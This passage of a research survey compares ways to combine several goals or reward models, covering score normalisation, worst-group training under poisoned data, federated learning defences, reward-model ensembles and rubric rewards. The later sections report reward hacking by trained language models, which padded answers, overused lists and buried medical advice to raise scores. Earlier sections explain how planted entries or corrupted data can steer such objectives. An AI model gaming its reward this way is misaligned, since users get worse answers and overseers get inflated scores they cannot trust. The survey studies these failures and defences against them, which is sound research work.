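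As a compromise, Demski mentions raising each score to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. The product is zero if any score is zero, so the AI never sacrifices a candidate completely. In the example where each score equals its share, the 40% candidate gets 40% of the resources. He expected this rule to have problems of its own, and it has at least one. If the scores are gains over inaction, a list with both $v$ and $-v$ brings back the deadlock.

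Better learning could fix some errors. Suppose plans with a predicted score above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. An AI that tracks how its plans turn out can lower its estimates for them and choose a plan with a predicted score of 0.989 instead. But this takes repeated experience, and an AI that optimises hard will look for extreme plans that nobody has tried.

A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, later worked through several examples in *AISC team report* (2023). In one, each action's measured score contains a random error, which is much larger for some actions than others. A very high score then mostly reflects a large error, and the expected true value falls back towards the average. An AI with correct beliefs about the errors allows for this and does as well as its information permits, but one with mistaken beliefs maximises the wrong average, which is Goodhart's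 law again. The team hoped averaging would still reduce the damage, but didn't think adding beliefs about the beliefs would help.

Averaging is the best rule for an AI whose probabilities are right, and Armstrong's argument is strongest in that case. Demski's doubts concern AIs whose probabilities are only good enough, as any real system's will be.

### Bob, who wants exactly one thing

Averages and sums can also be manipulated when the entries are people's preferences, and this is easy if the scores have no limit. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that if a rule maximises total utility, a person who reports the highest numbers for every item gets all the items. The scores therefore have to be rescaled before they are added.

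One option is to give every entry the same variance, the average squared distance of its scores from their mean. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends this as the best way to give each moral theory or person an equal say. It argues that a theory that scores all options the same has no influence, so a theory's influence is its distance from such indifference. With the ordinary measure of distance, that distance equals the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

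Cederborg objects in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that rescaling people's scores by their variance would let one unusual person control a powerful AI. In the paper's example, Bob gives one option the maximum score and all the others the minimum. Since his scores are almost all identical, their variance is tiny, and rescaling makes the gap between his favourite and the rest enormous.

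Suppose there are 100 options. Everyone except Bob likes the same 50 and dislikes the other 50. Bob's favourite is one that the others dislike, and he rates the remaining 99 equally. If each person's scores are scaled to a variance of 1, the others' good and bad options are 2 points apart, while Bob's favourite is $100/\sqrt{99} \approx 10.05$ points above everything else. Choosing Bob's favourite over an option the others like therefore gains him more than five of them lose together, which is 10 points.

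The same example gives very different results under other scalings that the normalization paper considers.

| What the scaling makes equal for everyone | Bob's gap | Ordinary gap | Opponents Bob can outvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score minus worst (range) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Best score minus mean | 1.01 | 2 | 0 |
| Variance | 10.05 | 2 | 5 |
| Average difference between two options | 50.5 | 2 | 25 |
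| Mean score minus worst | 100 | 2 | 49 |
| Average distance from the median | 100 | 2 | 49 |

With $m$ options, Bob's gap under variance scaling is about $\sqrt{m}$, so he can outvote roughly $\sqrt{m}/2$ people. To outvote 8 billion, he needs about $2.6 \times 10^{20}$ options. There could be more than that, because the options include every successor the AI could build. Cederborg imagines successors that give each person's delegate anywhere from 0 to $10^{20}$ votes, and the choices for just two delegates give about $10^{40}$ designs. An ordinary person would find many of these almost as good as the best one, but Bob wants one exact design, with complete control as soon as possible.

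Bob may not exist, and Cederborg doesn't argue that people like him are common. Cederborg also thinks the problem disappears when one person is weighing moral theories, because that person considers only a few actions. But an adversary who can plant an entry could write one like Bob's.

Range scaling and best-minus-mean scaling both avoid the problem, but best-minus-mean scaling has the reverse weakness. A person who likes 99 options equally and hates one gets a gap of 100 points, enough to block that option against 49 people. This is less dangerous than Bob's power because the AI can usually find a close substitute for a single blocked option.

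Range scaling looks safer. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) describes a 1999 result by Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens, who showed that scaling everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1 and then adding is the only method that satisfies a certain set of fairness conditions. Range scaling is also the only one of the five scalings compared in *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* that gives the same result when someone lists an option several times. Under variance scaling, Bob's power comes from the number of options, so he gains from every trivial variation on an option he doesn't want.

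But the range depends on the extreme options, even ones nobody would choose. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that adding or removing plainly inferior options can change the result. Suppose Ann prefers tea, Ben prefers coffee, and the two drinks tie. Then someone adds vinegar to the menu. Ben likes vinegar at least as much as tea, but Ann ranks it ten times as far below tea as coffee is. Ann's preference for tea over coffee now counts for only 0.1, while Ben's preference for coffee still counts for 1, so coffee wins.

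The normalization paper rejects range scaling for a different reason. In its example, Sophie is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives 1% to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer at the door asks where her family is. Range scaling makes one lie under the absolutist theory count as much as the whole gap between best and worst under the utilitarian one, so she mustn't lie, even if her confidence in absolutism is only 0.000001%. A candidate that assigns only two values can therefore outweigh far more probable candidates on which the choice matters little.

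### One extreme entry under three rules

Under a worst-case target that scores inaction at 0, Bob can't force his option on people it would hurt. But every other option leaves him at 0, so an option that helps everyone else only ties with inaction, and the target won't favour it unless the designers add a tie-break for helping.

Letting the AI randomise makes this worse. Suppose a good plan scores 1 for everyone else and 0 for Bob, while Bob's option scores 1 for him and −1 for everyone else. If the AI picks Bob's option with probability $p$, his expected score is $p$ and everyone else's is $1 - 2p$. The minimum is highest when these are equal, at $p = 1/3$, so an AI that maximises it gives Bob a one-in-three chance of complete control, whether there are five other people or 8 billion. If his option scores −100 for the others, his chance falls to about 1%.

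| Rule | Bob, who values one option | An entry that is exactly $-v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, with inaction at 0 | Stalls the AI, or gets a chance of his option if it randomises | The AI does nothing |
| Sum of scores between 0 and 1 | Loses to any two firm opponents | Cancels one entry for $v$ |
| Sum of scores with equal variance | Outvotes about $\sqrt{m}/2$ opponents | Cancels one entry for $v$ |

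Of these three, the sum of bounded scores gives a single extreme entry the least influence, but it is more vulnerable to many planted entries. A hundred identical planted entries count a hundred times in a sum but only once in a minimum. An adversary who can easily create entries would therefore rather attack the sum, while one who can insert only a single entry would rather attack the minimum. The median also resists a single extreme entry, but it fails once planted entries become the majority.

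## Evidence from training in which some participants are corrupted

Machine learning engineers already use a small version of a worst-case target. In worst-group training, the data come from several groups of people or several participants, and the aim is to make the model's largest error on any of them as small as possible. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, write this as

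$$\min_{h}\ \max_{k}\ \epsilon_k(h)$$

where $\epsilon_k(h)$ is the average error of model $h$ on group $k$. If each group's score is minus its error, this is maximin with one candidate per group. Most of the models are small classifiers of photos, comments or loan applicants, so researchers can cheaply corrupt some of the data and measure the damage.

### How weight moves to the worst group

Diana and colleagues use this algorithm:

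1. Give each group a weight equal to its share of the data.
2. Fit the model with the lowest weighted error.
3. Measure that model's error on each group.
4. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta \epsilon_k}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, so that groups with high errors gain on the others.
5. Go back to step 2. After the last round, the final model is a random draw from all the models fitted so far.

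With $K$ groups, the worst-group error comes within $\delta$ of the best possible after $\ln K / (2\delta^2)$ rounds, which is about 555 for 16 groups and $\delta = 0.05$. The proof assumes that step 2 finds the best model exactly, which isn't realistic for neural networks. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) instead alternates small changes to the network with small changes to the weights, and *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) still uses that approach.

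Suppose a group makes up 1% of the data and its error stays at 0.9, while everyone else's stays at 0.1. With a step size of 0.5, the group's weight relative to everyone else's grows by a factor of $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, each round. The group has more than half the total weight after 12 rounds and about 97% after 20.

The reason for the high error makes no difference. The group could be a neglected minority, or its records could be false.

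### A group as small as the corruption

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, study an adversary who controls a randomly chosen share $\alpha$ of the training records and can replace them with anything. An adversary who can write records is more dangerous to a worst-case objective than one who can only choose among fixed records. Blum and colleagues argue informally that if a group's share of the data is only about $\alpha$, the adversary can keep the group's error high whatever the learner does.

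Suppose the adversary controls 1% of 100,000 records, and the group is 1% of the population. About 990 of the 99,000 honest records then come from the group. With its 1,000 records, the adversary can add a copy of each of those 990 with the opposite label. Every model then gets one record in each pair wrong, so the group's measured error is always 50%.

The true error could be lower if the learner guesses well, for instance by assuming that the group resembles everyone else. But the same data could have come from a population in which all of the group's true labels were reversed. Any model has a true error of at least 50% on that group in at least one of the two populations.

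Average error barely changes, because even a 50% error on 1% of the population adds only half a percentage point. More generally, for a group that makes up a share $r$ of the population, the adversary can supply up to

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)r+\alpha}$$

of the group's training records. With $\alpha$ at 1%, this gives the following results.

| Group's share of population | Share of its records the adversary can supply | Rise in average error if the group's error rises by that much |
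|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 1.0 points |
| 10% | 9% | 0.9 points |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5 points |
| 0.1% | 91% | 0.1 points |

The damage extends beyond the small group. Once that group's measured error is stuck at 50%, models with 5% and 40% error on everyone else score the same. Diana and colleagues have a second algorithm that breaks such ties by minimising average error while keeping every group's error within a chosen cap. But no model can meet a cap below 50% here, and a cap of 50% does nothing to lower a 30% error on another minority.

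Some other fairness rules do worse. Blum and colleagues prove that if a model must have the same true and false positive rates in both groups, the adversary can force 50% error on the large group too. Randomizing the predictions limits the loss of accuracy under some milder rules, but it doesn't help with this one.

### Training on the hardest records

Worst-case training can go wrong even without an adversary. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested methods that train without group labels and concentrate on the records the model currently gets most wrong. One of them, CVaR (conditional value at risk), trains on the hardest records, which make up a fixed fraction of the data.

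The first dataset Zhai and colleagues used had 5,049 training records on whether criminal defendants reoffended. The worst-case methods were unstable and less accurate than ordinary training, even for the worst-off group. After the researchers removed the 1,000 hardest records, the same methods became stable and accurate. They then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, which barely affected ordinary training but made the worst-case methods do much worse. This is good evidence that false labels do more damage under a worst-case objective, though some of the 1,000 removed records were probably correct but unusual.

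The proposed remedy, DORO, discards a small fraction of the hardest records in each batch and applies the worst-case method to the rest. These are the accuracies for the worst-off group.

| Task | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| Blond hair in celebrity photos | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| Toxic online comments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

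Trimming helped on all three tasks. But Zhai and colleagues chose the best models and settings using validation data with group labels, and found no satisfactory way to choose without those labels. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the filter is not guaranteed to converge and can fail even at estimating an average.

On the photos, worst-group accuracy was highest when the method discarded 0.5% of records and fell when it discarded more. The smallest group was about 0.8% of the data, so a filter that discards 1% could in principle remove the whole group.

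Zhai and colleagues' guarantee is also weak for small groups. If a group is a share $r$ of the population and a share $\varepsilon$ of the data is corrupt, their upper bound on the worst group's loss is never lower than

$$\frac{3\sigma}{r}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

where $\sigma$ limits the root-mean-square loss on clean data. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.3 and 1% of the data is corrupt. For a group that is a quarter of the population, this expression is 0.36. For a group that is 1% of the population it is 9, which guarantees nothing.

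### Participants with inflated losses

In federated learning, many devices or organisations train a shared model by sending updates to a server without sharing their data. Some methods give more influence to participants with high losses, so that the model works for everyone. A participant can therefore gain influence by appearing to be poorly served by the model, just as raters can by exaggerating.

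Suppose 100 participants have similar photos with yes-or-no labels, and one participant's labels are all reversed. Nothing in the model's input identifies the participant, so if its error rate is $e$ for the honest participants, it is $1-e$ for the corrupted one. Worst-participant training minimises the larger of the two, which gives $e = 50\%$, the same as random guessing. Ordinary training minimises $0.99e + 0.01(1-e)$, which gives $e = 0$. Under worst-participant training, one corrupted participant is therefore enough to reproduce the deadlock between $v$ and $-v$.

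Li, Hu and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in *Ditto* with a milder objective, a soft minimum that uses losses in place of scores. They gave some devices false labels and recorded accuracy on the honest devices for two image datasets, Fashion MNIST (clothing) and FEMNIST (handwriting).

| Corrupted devices | Clothing, ordinary | Clothing, fairness-weighted | Handwriting, ordinary | Handwriting, fairness-weighted |
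|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 90.9% | 80.4% | 80.9% |
| 20% | 89.7% | 75.1% | 77.3% | 63.6% |
| 50% | 85.5% | 63.7% | 72.7% | 56.2% |

Fairness weighting barely reduced accuracy when no devices were corrupted. With a fifth of the devices corrupted, it reduced accuracy by about 14 percentage points on both datasets, and accuracy fell further when Li and colleagues strengthened the weighting.

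This happens because, at the setting in the table, a device's influence is proportional to $e^{\text{loss}}$. If honest devices have a loss of 0.3 and corrupted ones a loss of 2.3, each corrupted device counts about 7.4 times as much as an honest one. If a fifth of the devices are corrupted, they have 65% of the influence.

### Telling a minority from an attacker

In this kind of training, participants with unusual needs look abnormal, so a defence that ignores abnormal-looking participants would ignore them too. *FLARE* (2025) makes a related criticism, arguing that the main weakness of standard defences is their assumption that malicious updates are statistical outliers.

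*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which each participant multiplies its update by its loss and sends the server only the product. A product of size 6 could come from a loss of 3 and an update of size 2, a loss of 1 and an update of size 6, or an attacker who inflated the update.

The experiments covered three defences against seven kinds of attack on four datasets, with ten honest and four malicious participants in each round. The table shows the range across datasets. "High-loss" means the 20% of honest updates with the highest losses, which the fairness weighting is meant to help.

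| Defence | High-loss honest updates rejected | Malicious updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| H-nobs, which rejects large updates | 22–36% | 61–69% |
| BOBA, which looks for a plausible mix of classes | 0–6% | 14–37% |
| FUSE | 0–10% | 86–99.8% |

Under the attacks that confused it most, the size filter rejected 70–92% of the high-loss honest updates.

FUSE does better because the server has 20 trusted, labelled examples of each class. From these it estimates what an honest update for each class should look like. It first rejects updates that are far too large, then those that don't fit any mixture of the honest patterns. On one set of photos, FUSE's accuracy under the worst attack was 73.9%, compared with 43.8% for the best competing method.

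This test assumes that honest participants differ only in how common each class is in their data. A minority whose photos themselves look different could fail it, and an attacker who imitates a plausible mixture can pass it. One such attack cut accuracy from 82.4% to 65.6%. The defense also requires guessing how many attackers there are. When the server allowed for four and there were none, honest participants kept only 61% of the influence that fairness weighting gives them, compared with 84% when there were four.

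Another defence is to limit how far any participant can move the model. Li and colleagues tried this on the handwriting data with ordinary averaging, against attackers who exaggerated the size of their updates. Capping the size of updates raised accuracy from 51.7% to 79.5% when 10% of devices were malicious, but lowered it from 36.4% to 6.1% when 20% were. They also tried several filters, each of which either made accuracy less equal across devices or failed to stop the attack.

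Designers could also refuse to protect groups below a minimum size. This can make sense even without an adversary, because small samples give unreliable error estimates and a small group may look worst by chance. But the minimum would have to be large. If 1% of the data is corrupt, every protected group must be at least 9% of the population to keep the adversary's share of any group's records below a tenth, and many real minorities are smaller than that.

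Li and colleagues propose giving each device a personal model that stays fairly close to the shared one. With a fifth of devices corrupted, this method reached 94.4% accuracy on the clothing data, better than either shared model. It works well for photo classifiers, but a powerful AI's actions would affect everyone, and people can't each have a personal version of the result.

### Weighting participants by fairness

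Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, consider lenders who train a model together. A malicious lender could submit a model that is accurate but treats two demographic groups very differently, and defences that look for inaccurate models would miss it. A server that weights lenders by fairness may also be open to attack. An earlier rule, FairFed, gives more weight to lenders whose unfairness is close to the average, so an attacker can gain weight by matching the average. In the one test where this worked, the attacker's weight rose only from 34.2% to 34.9%, and the attacker had to remove most of the bias from its model.

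Fairis gives each lender a weight proportional to $\eta - F_k$, where $F_k$ is its unfairness score from 0 to 1 and $\eta$ is slightly above 1. With $\eta = 1.01$ and three lenders scoring 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, the first gets about 6% of the weight. The server also caps the size of updates, since a lender with little weight could otherwise send an enormous one. The cap shrank 9% to 31% of honest updates, depending on the setup.

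On Taiwanese credit data, Fairis cut the weight from a third to 20% for an attacker whose accuracy was within about half a percentage point of normal. On American income data, it gave attackers at the three weaker settings slightly more than a third, because the honest participants' models were even less fair on average. Fairis also assumes that everyone reports their unfairness score truthfully, so it doesn't solve misreporting.

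Worst-group training gives more weight to participants with bad scores, while this method gives them less, so nobody gains by looking worse. But an honest lender with unusual customers may also score badly and lose influence, which defeats the purpose of protecting whoever is worst off.

### Shared tasks and opposed goals

In these experiments, the honest groups all want accurate predictions, and a better model can often reduce everyone's error at once. Only the corrupted participants work against that goal. With a worst-case target over people's utility functions, two honest people may want opposite things, so conflict can remain after designers have removed every attacker.

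Predictions also have correct answers. FUSE can use trusted examples because someone can check whether a photo shows a cat. It's much harder to say what would count as a trusted example of the right utility function, especially if people disagree about which function is right.

Pooling data across participants can provide another safeguard. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, assume that a demographic group's data follow the same pattern whichever participant holds them. Their method therefore combines a group's records across, say, 20 hospitals, so an attacker who controls one hospital controls only part of the group's data. If each hospital were a separate entry on the list instead, the attacker would control a whole entry. People in the same demographic group don't necessarily share values, so designers can't safely pool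 utility functions this way.

Finally, training always produces some model, however bad the worst group's error is, but an AI with a status quo baseline can choose to do nothing. Corruption that lowers accuracy in these experiments could leave such an AI idle, and none of the experiments measures how often that would happen.

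## Experiments that optimise against several reward models at once

Researchers directly test whether an optimizer can score well on every listed goal and still do badly. They train several reward models, search for answers that score well on all of them, and grade those answers with a scorer that was not used in the search. An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores are combined. If the search uses the lowest score, the ensemble is a worst-case target, with each reward model as one candidate goal.

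The candidate reward models in these tests are mostly repeated estimates of what raters prefer, whereas each reward model in MaxMin-RLHF represented a different group of people. We can therefore learn from these tests about concerns that none of the models covers, but not about how rival values block one another.

### Five reward models and a gold-standard scorer

The simplest optimizer is best-of-*n* selection, in which a language model writes *n* answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger *n* means stronger optimization. In overoptimization, the reward model's score keeps rising as optimization gets stronger, while true quality rises at first and then falls.

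Tracking true quality through a long search takes millions of judgements, too many for people to make. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), the first study of ensembles as a defence, used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement. The researchers used this gold-standard scorer to choose between pairs of answers, then trained much smaller reward models on those choices.

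Each ensemble had five of these small models. They shared training data and settings and differed only in random seed, which changed the order of the data and the starting values of the final scoring layer. Because human raters disagree with each other about a quarter of the time or more, Coste and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment with 25% of the training labels wrong.

Coste and colleagues combined the five reward models' scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises answers that the models disagree about. Suppose a good answer scores 2 on all five models, and a bad one scores 1 on four of them and 11 on the fifth. The bad answer wins on the average, by 3 to 2, but loses on the lowest score, by 2 to 1. It also loses under the variance penalty, where it scores −5 against the good answer's 2 with the multiplier of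 0.5 that they used.

The search covered up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Choosing answers by the lowest score or with the variance penalty caused no overoptimization, but choosing them by the average score did when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final model noticeably worse.

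These are strong results for the minimum, but Coste and colleagues say they depend on at least one member of the ensemble not overrating the answer. Their setup made this condition fairly easy to meet, because the gold-standard scorer had also labelled the training data. If that scorer gave long answers higher scores, for example, the experiment would have counted length as part of true quality. It could detect the small models' errors in copying the scorer, but not a bias they all learned from it.

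### Exploits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences to test whether it matters where the differences between an ensemble's members come from. A language model first learns from a large body of text (pretraining) and then from a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning). They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each model five times for each task. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

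Reward models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same answers. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks 2.88 on average. Other models with the same pretraining scored them 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored them 2.35.

Eisenstein and colleagues also encountered the zero-point problem. Comparisons between two answers determine only the difference between their scores, so the zero point can differ between reward models and between prompts. They fixed this by training each model to make the two scores in a pair add up to roughly zero.

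The table gives results for the largest reward models under best-of-*n* selection. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a bigger reward model scored the selected answer higher than one from the starting model.

| Scoring rule | Summaries of Reddit posts, *n* = 64 | Helpful answers, *n* = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Different fine-tuning, average | 87.3% | 80.5% |
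| Different fine-tuning, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Different pretraining, average | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Every ensemble beat the single model, and varying the pretraining helped more than varying the fine-tuning. Using the minimum score did worse than using the average, except on summaries with the smallest reward models, where it did slightly better. The minimum probably did worse because it is noisier. If five judges make independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average error has a standard deviation of $0.45\sigma$ and the lowest error has a standard deviation of $0.67\sigma$.

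The bigger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the small ones, so it may have shared some of their errors. A second evaluator that wasn't trained on that data found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the trained models were writing, and found habits that the ensemble had failed to prevent:

- On the helpfulness task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Raters had shown no taste for lists, which were equally common among the answers they preferred and the ones they rejected.
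- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the text they copied from the original post also doubled.
- Summaries of news articles, which the researchers trained for factual accuracy, became shorter and left out numbers. A summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

These ensembles used the average score. Using the minimum instead might have helped with the lists, since only three of the five members led to them when used alone. It is unlikely to have helped with the length of summaries or the missing numbers, because training on any single member led to the same changes.

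Ensembles of reward models are good at flagging doubtful cases that resemble their training data. Strongly optimising a language model for reward moves it towards unusual answers that are unlike that data. The reward models may then all extrapolate in the same wrong way, and their agreement can be mistaken for confidence.

### Why a minimum lets shared error through

Suppose judge $j$ gives an answer the score

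$$s_j = q + c + u_j$$

where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $c$ is an error that all the judges make on that answer, and $u_j$ is judge $j$'s own error. Since $q$ and $c$ are the same for every judge,

$$\min_j s_j = q + c + \min_j u_j$$

so the whole of $c$ remains in the lowest score. For example, suppose three judges all overrate padding by 5 points.

| Answer | $q$ | $c$ | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average | Lowest |
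|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 8 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Long and padded | 5 | 5 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The padded answer is worse, but every judge scores it higher, so its average, median, minimum and soft minimum scores are higher too. A variance penalty doesn't change the ranking, because the judges' scores vary equally for both answers.

Now suppose that padding impresses only the first two judges. The third gives the padded answer 5 points, which lowers the answer's average to 8.3, still above the good answer's 8. But its lowest score is now 5, so the good answer wins when answers are compared by their minimum. This illustrates Coste and colleagues' condition, because the minimum needs only one judge to mark the padded answer down, while the average may need several.

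Adding judges of the same kind doesn't remove $c$. If the judges' own errors are independent and normal, the lowest of five errors averages $1.16\sigma$ below zero, and the lowest of 100 averages $2.51\sigma$ below. Taking the lowest score therefore lowers both answers equally on average and leaves the padded one 5 points too high. The omitted-feature theorem describes the same weakness in a list of goals when none of them depends on the missing feature.

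Could designers at least detect the shared error by studying the judges' scores? Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that they can't, unless they have some outside measure of quality or make further assumptions about the errors. The proof takes any function $h$ of the answer that averages zero over the candidate answers, and replaces $q$ with $q + h$ and $c$ with $c - h$. Every score stays the same:

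$$(q + h) + (c - h) + u_j = q + c + u_j$$

The padded answer's scores of 11, 9 and 10 are equally consistent with a quality of 5 plus a shared error of 5, or a quality of 10 with no shared error. The judges disagree by the same amount in both cases, so a system that refers answers to humans only when its judges disagree couldn't distinguish them.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Real judges' errors are partly shared and partly their own. If all $J$ judges have errors of the same size, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$, Afrin and Shihab show that the panel's average is as reliable as the average of

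$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

judges with uncorrelated errors. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth $5/3$, or about 1.7. However many more judges the designers add, the number never exceeds $1/\rho$, which is 2 in this case.

Several teams have measured this with language models as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that its nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds 3.5 for a panel of ten. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels data for online shopping, 21 combinations of models and prompts are equivalent to about 2.6. The last column below applies the formula to an unlimited number of similar judges. The correlation for the panel of ten is calculated from its effective number.

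| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number | Limit with more judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

The formula describes averages, but for a minimum, or any rule requiring unanimity, the important cases are those in which all the judges are wrong together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

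Using more varied judges helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed doesn't get rid of shared errors. The *SynthAVE* panel was still more accurate than any of its members, so a panel of judges can be useful even when it is equivalent to only two or three independent ones.

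### Harder searches find larger errors

A small shared error may be harmless if the system scores only one answer, but a search picks out the answers on which the error is largest. Afrin and Shihab put a limit on the damage. Suppose the system picks the best of $K$ answers by the judges' average, and the average's error has variance $v$ and is no more prone to extreme values than a normal distribution. Leaving aside any constant that the judges add to every answer, the winner's expected score exceeds its true quality by at most

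$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

If five judges' errors each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with one another, $v$ is 0.6. The limit is then about 2.0 for 32 answers and 2.9 for 1,024. If the errors were uncorrelated, the limit for 32 answers would be 1.2. With an unlimited number of judges and a correlation of 0.5, it would still be 1.9. The expected loss in quality relative to the best available answer is at most twice the limit.

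This theorem covers weighted averages whose weights the designers fix in advance, but not a minimum, which can depend on a different judge for each answer.

Afrin and Shihab tested the minimum as a way to combine judges' scores. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of several hundred school maths problems, and five judges' combined scores determined which answer was picked for each problem. On the 120 test problems, the answer with the highest average score was correct 10.0% of the time and the answer with the highest minimum score 10.8%, a difference well within the noise. None of the other rules they tried clearly beat the average. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the problems, so every rule missed most of the available gains.

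The five-judge panels still outperformed single judges by about 2.8 percentage points and overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. But the model solved only about 3% of the problems in a single attempt, so there were few correct answers for any rule to select.

Researchers continue to use worst-case scoring. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum of several reward estimates when training a language model directly on comparisons. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) compared several ways of scoring responses, using a model with 1.1 billion parameters. On one set of human preferences about helpfulness, a single reward model predicted 44.6% of choices correctly, compared with 55.0% for an ensemble's average and 54.8% for its minimum. Their own method trains several specialised components and merges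 them into one reward model. When used for reinforcement learning, it generally led to higher scores from a larger reward model than the ensembles did, though those scores still fell after peaking.

### Rubrics in which everything must pass

Many recent systems replace the reward model with a rubric, a checklist of criteria for each prompt. A language model judge decides which criteria an answer meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the two usual ways to turn the verdicts into a reward: add up the weights of the criteria met, or ask the judge for one overall score. A third way is to give a reward of 1 only if the answer meets every criterion. Since each criterion is scored 1 or 0, this is the same as taking the minimum score.

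An all-or-nothing reward, given only when a response meets every criterion, did well in a test of whether models follow complicated instructions. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained a model with three different rewards and measured how often its responses met all the criteria in a benchmark's rubrics. The all-or-nothing reward led to a score of 58.1%, compared with 53.6% for a reward based on the fraction of criteria met and 55.7% for a mixture of the two. The benchmark is scored the same all-or-nothing way, so the result shows that the model got better at satisfying a complete list, but not whether its responses changed in other ways. The researchers also had to add criteria against cheating, because without them the model wrote overlong answers and stray text that misled the judge.

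*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) is more relevant to the question of unlisted concerns. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, using a rubric for each question. They then measured how much of the rubric the answers covered and how appropriate the answers were by physicians' criteria that were not used in training. A language model applied both sets of criteria.

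With a weighted sum of rewards, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to collect easy points. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

The researchers then put the same criteria, unchanged, into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Their full method also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. In one version, they merged everything into a single group that an answer had to pass in full.

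| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups that must pass, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Full method | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Full method, one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Rewarding a group of criteria only when all of them passed recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without losing coverage, but even the strictest version ended far below the untrained model. The strict rule had no clear advantage, since allowing partial credit within groups gave 36.3 and a single overall score did about as well. The improvement seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately.

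The researchers attribute the remaining loss to the way the reward still adds up credit across groups, so that extra material can still raise it. This can't fully explain the loss, because the version with a single group had no credit to add across groups and was no more appropriate. The researchers added failure clauses because all-must-pass scoring has another limit: "conjunction acts only on what the criteria name". Before training, they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Merely naming a medical item raised the reward by 7.3 points under the weighted sum, and grouping removed this gain. But deleting the key piece of advice lowered the reward by only 0.8 points under the grouped criteria, less than the change from a harmless paraphrase. Adding a needless high-risk test lowered it by 1.4 points under the grouped criteria and by 5.8 under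 the full method, whose failure clauses could cover such additions.

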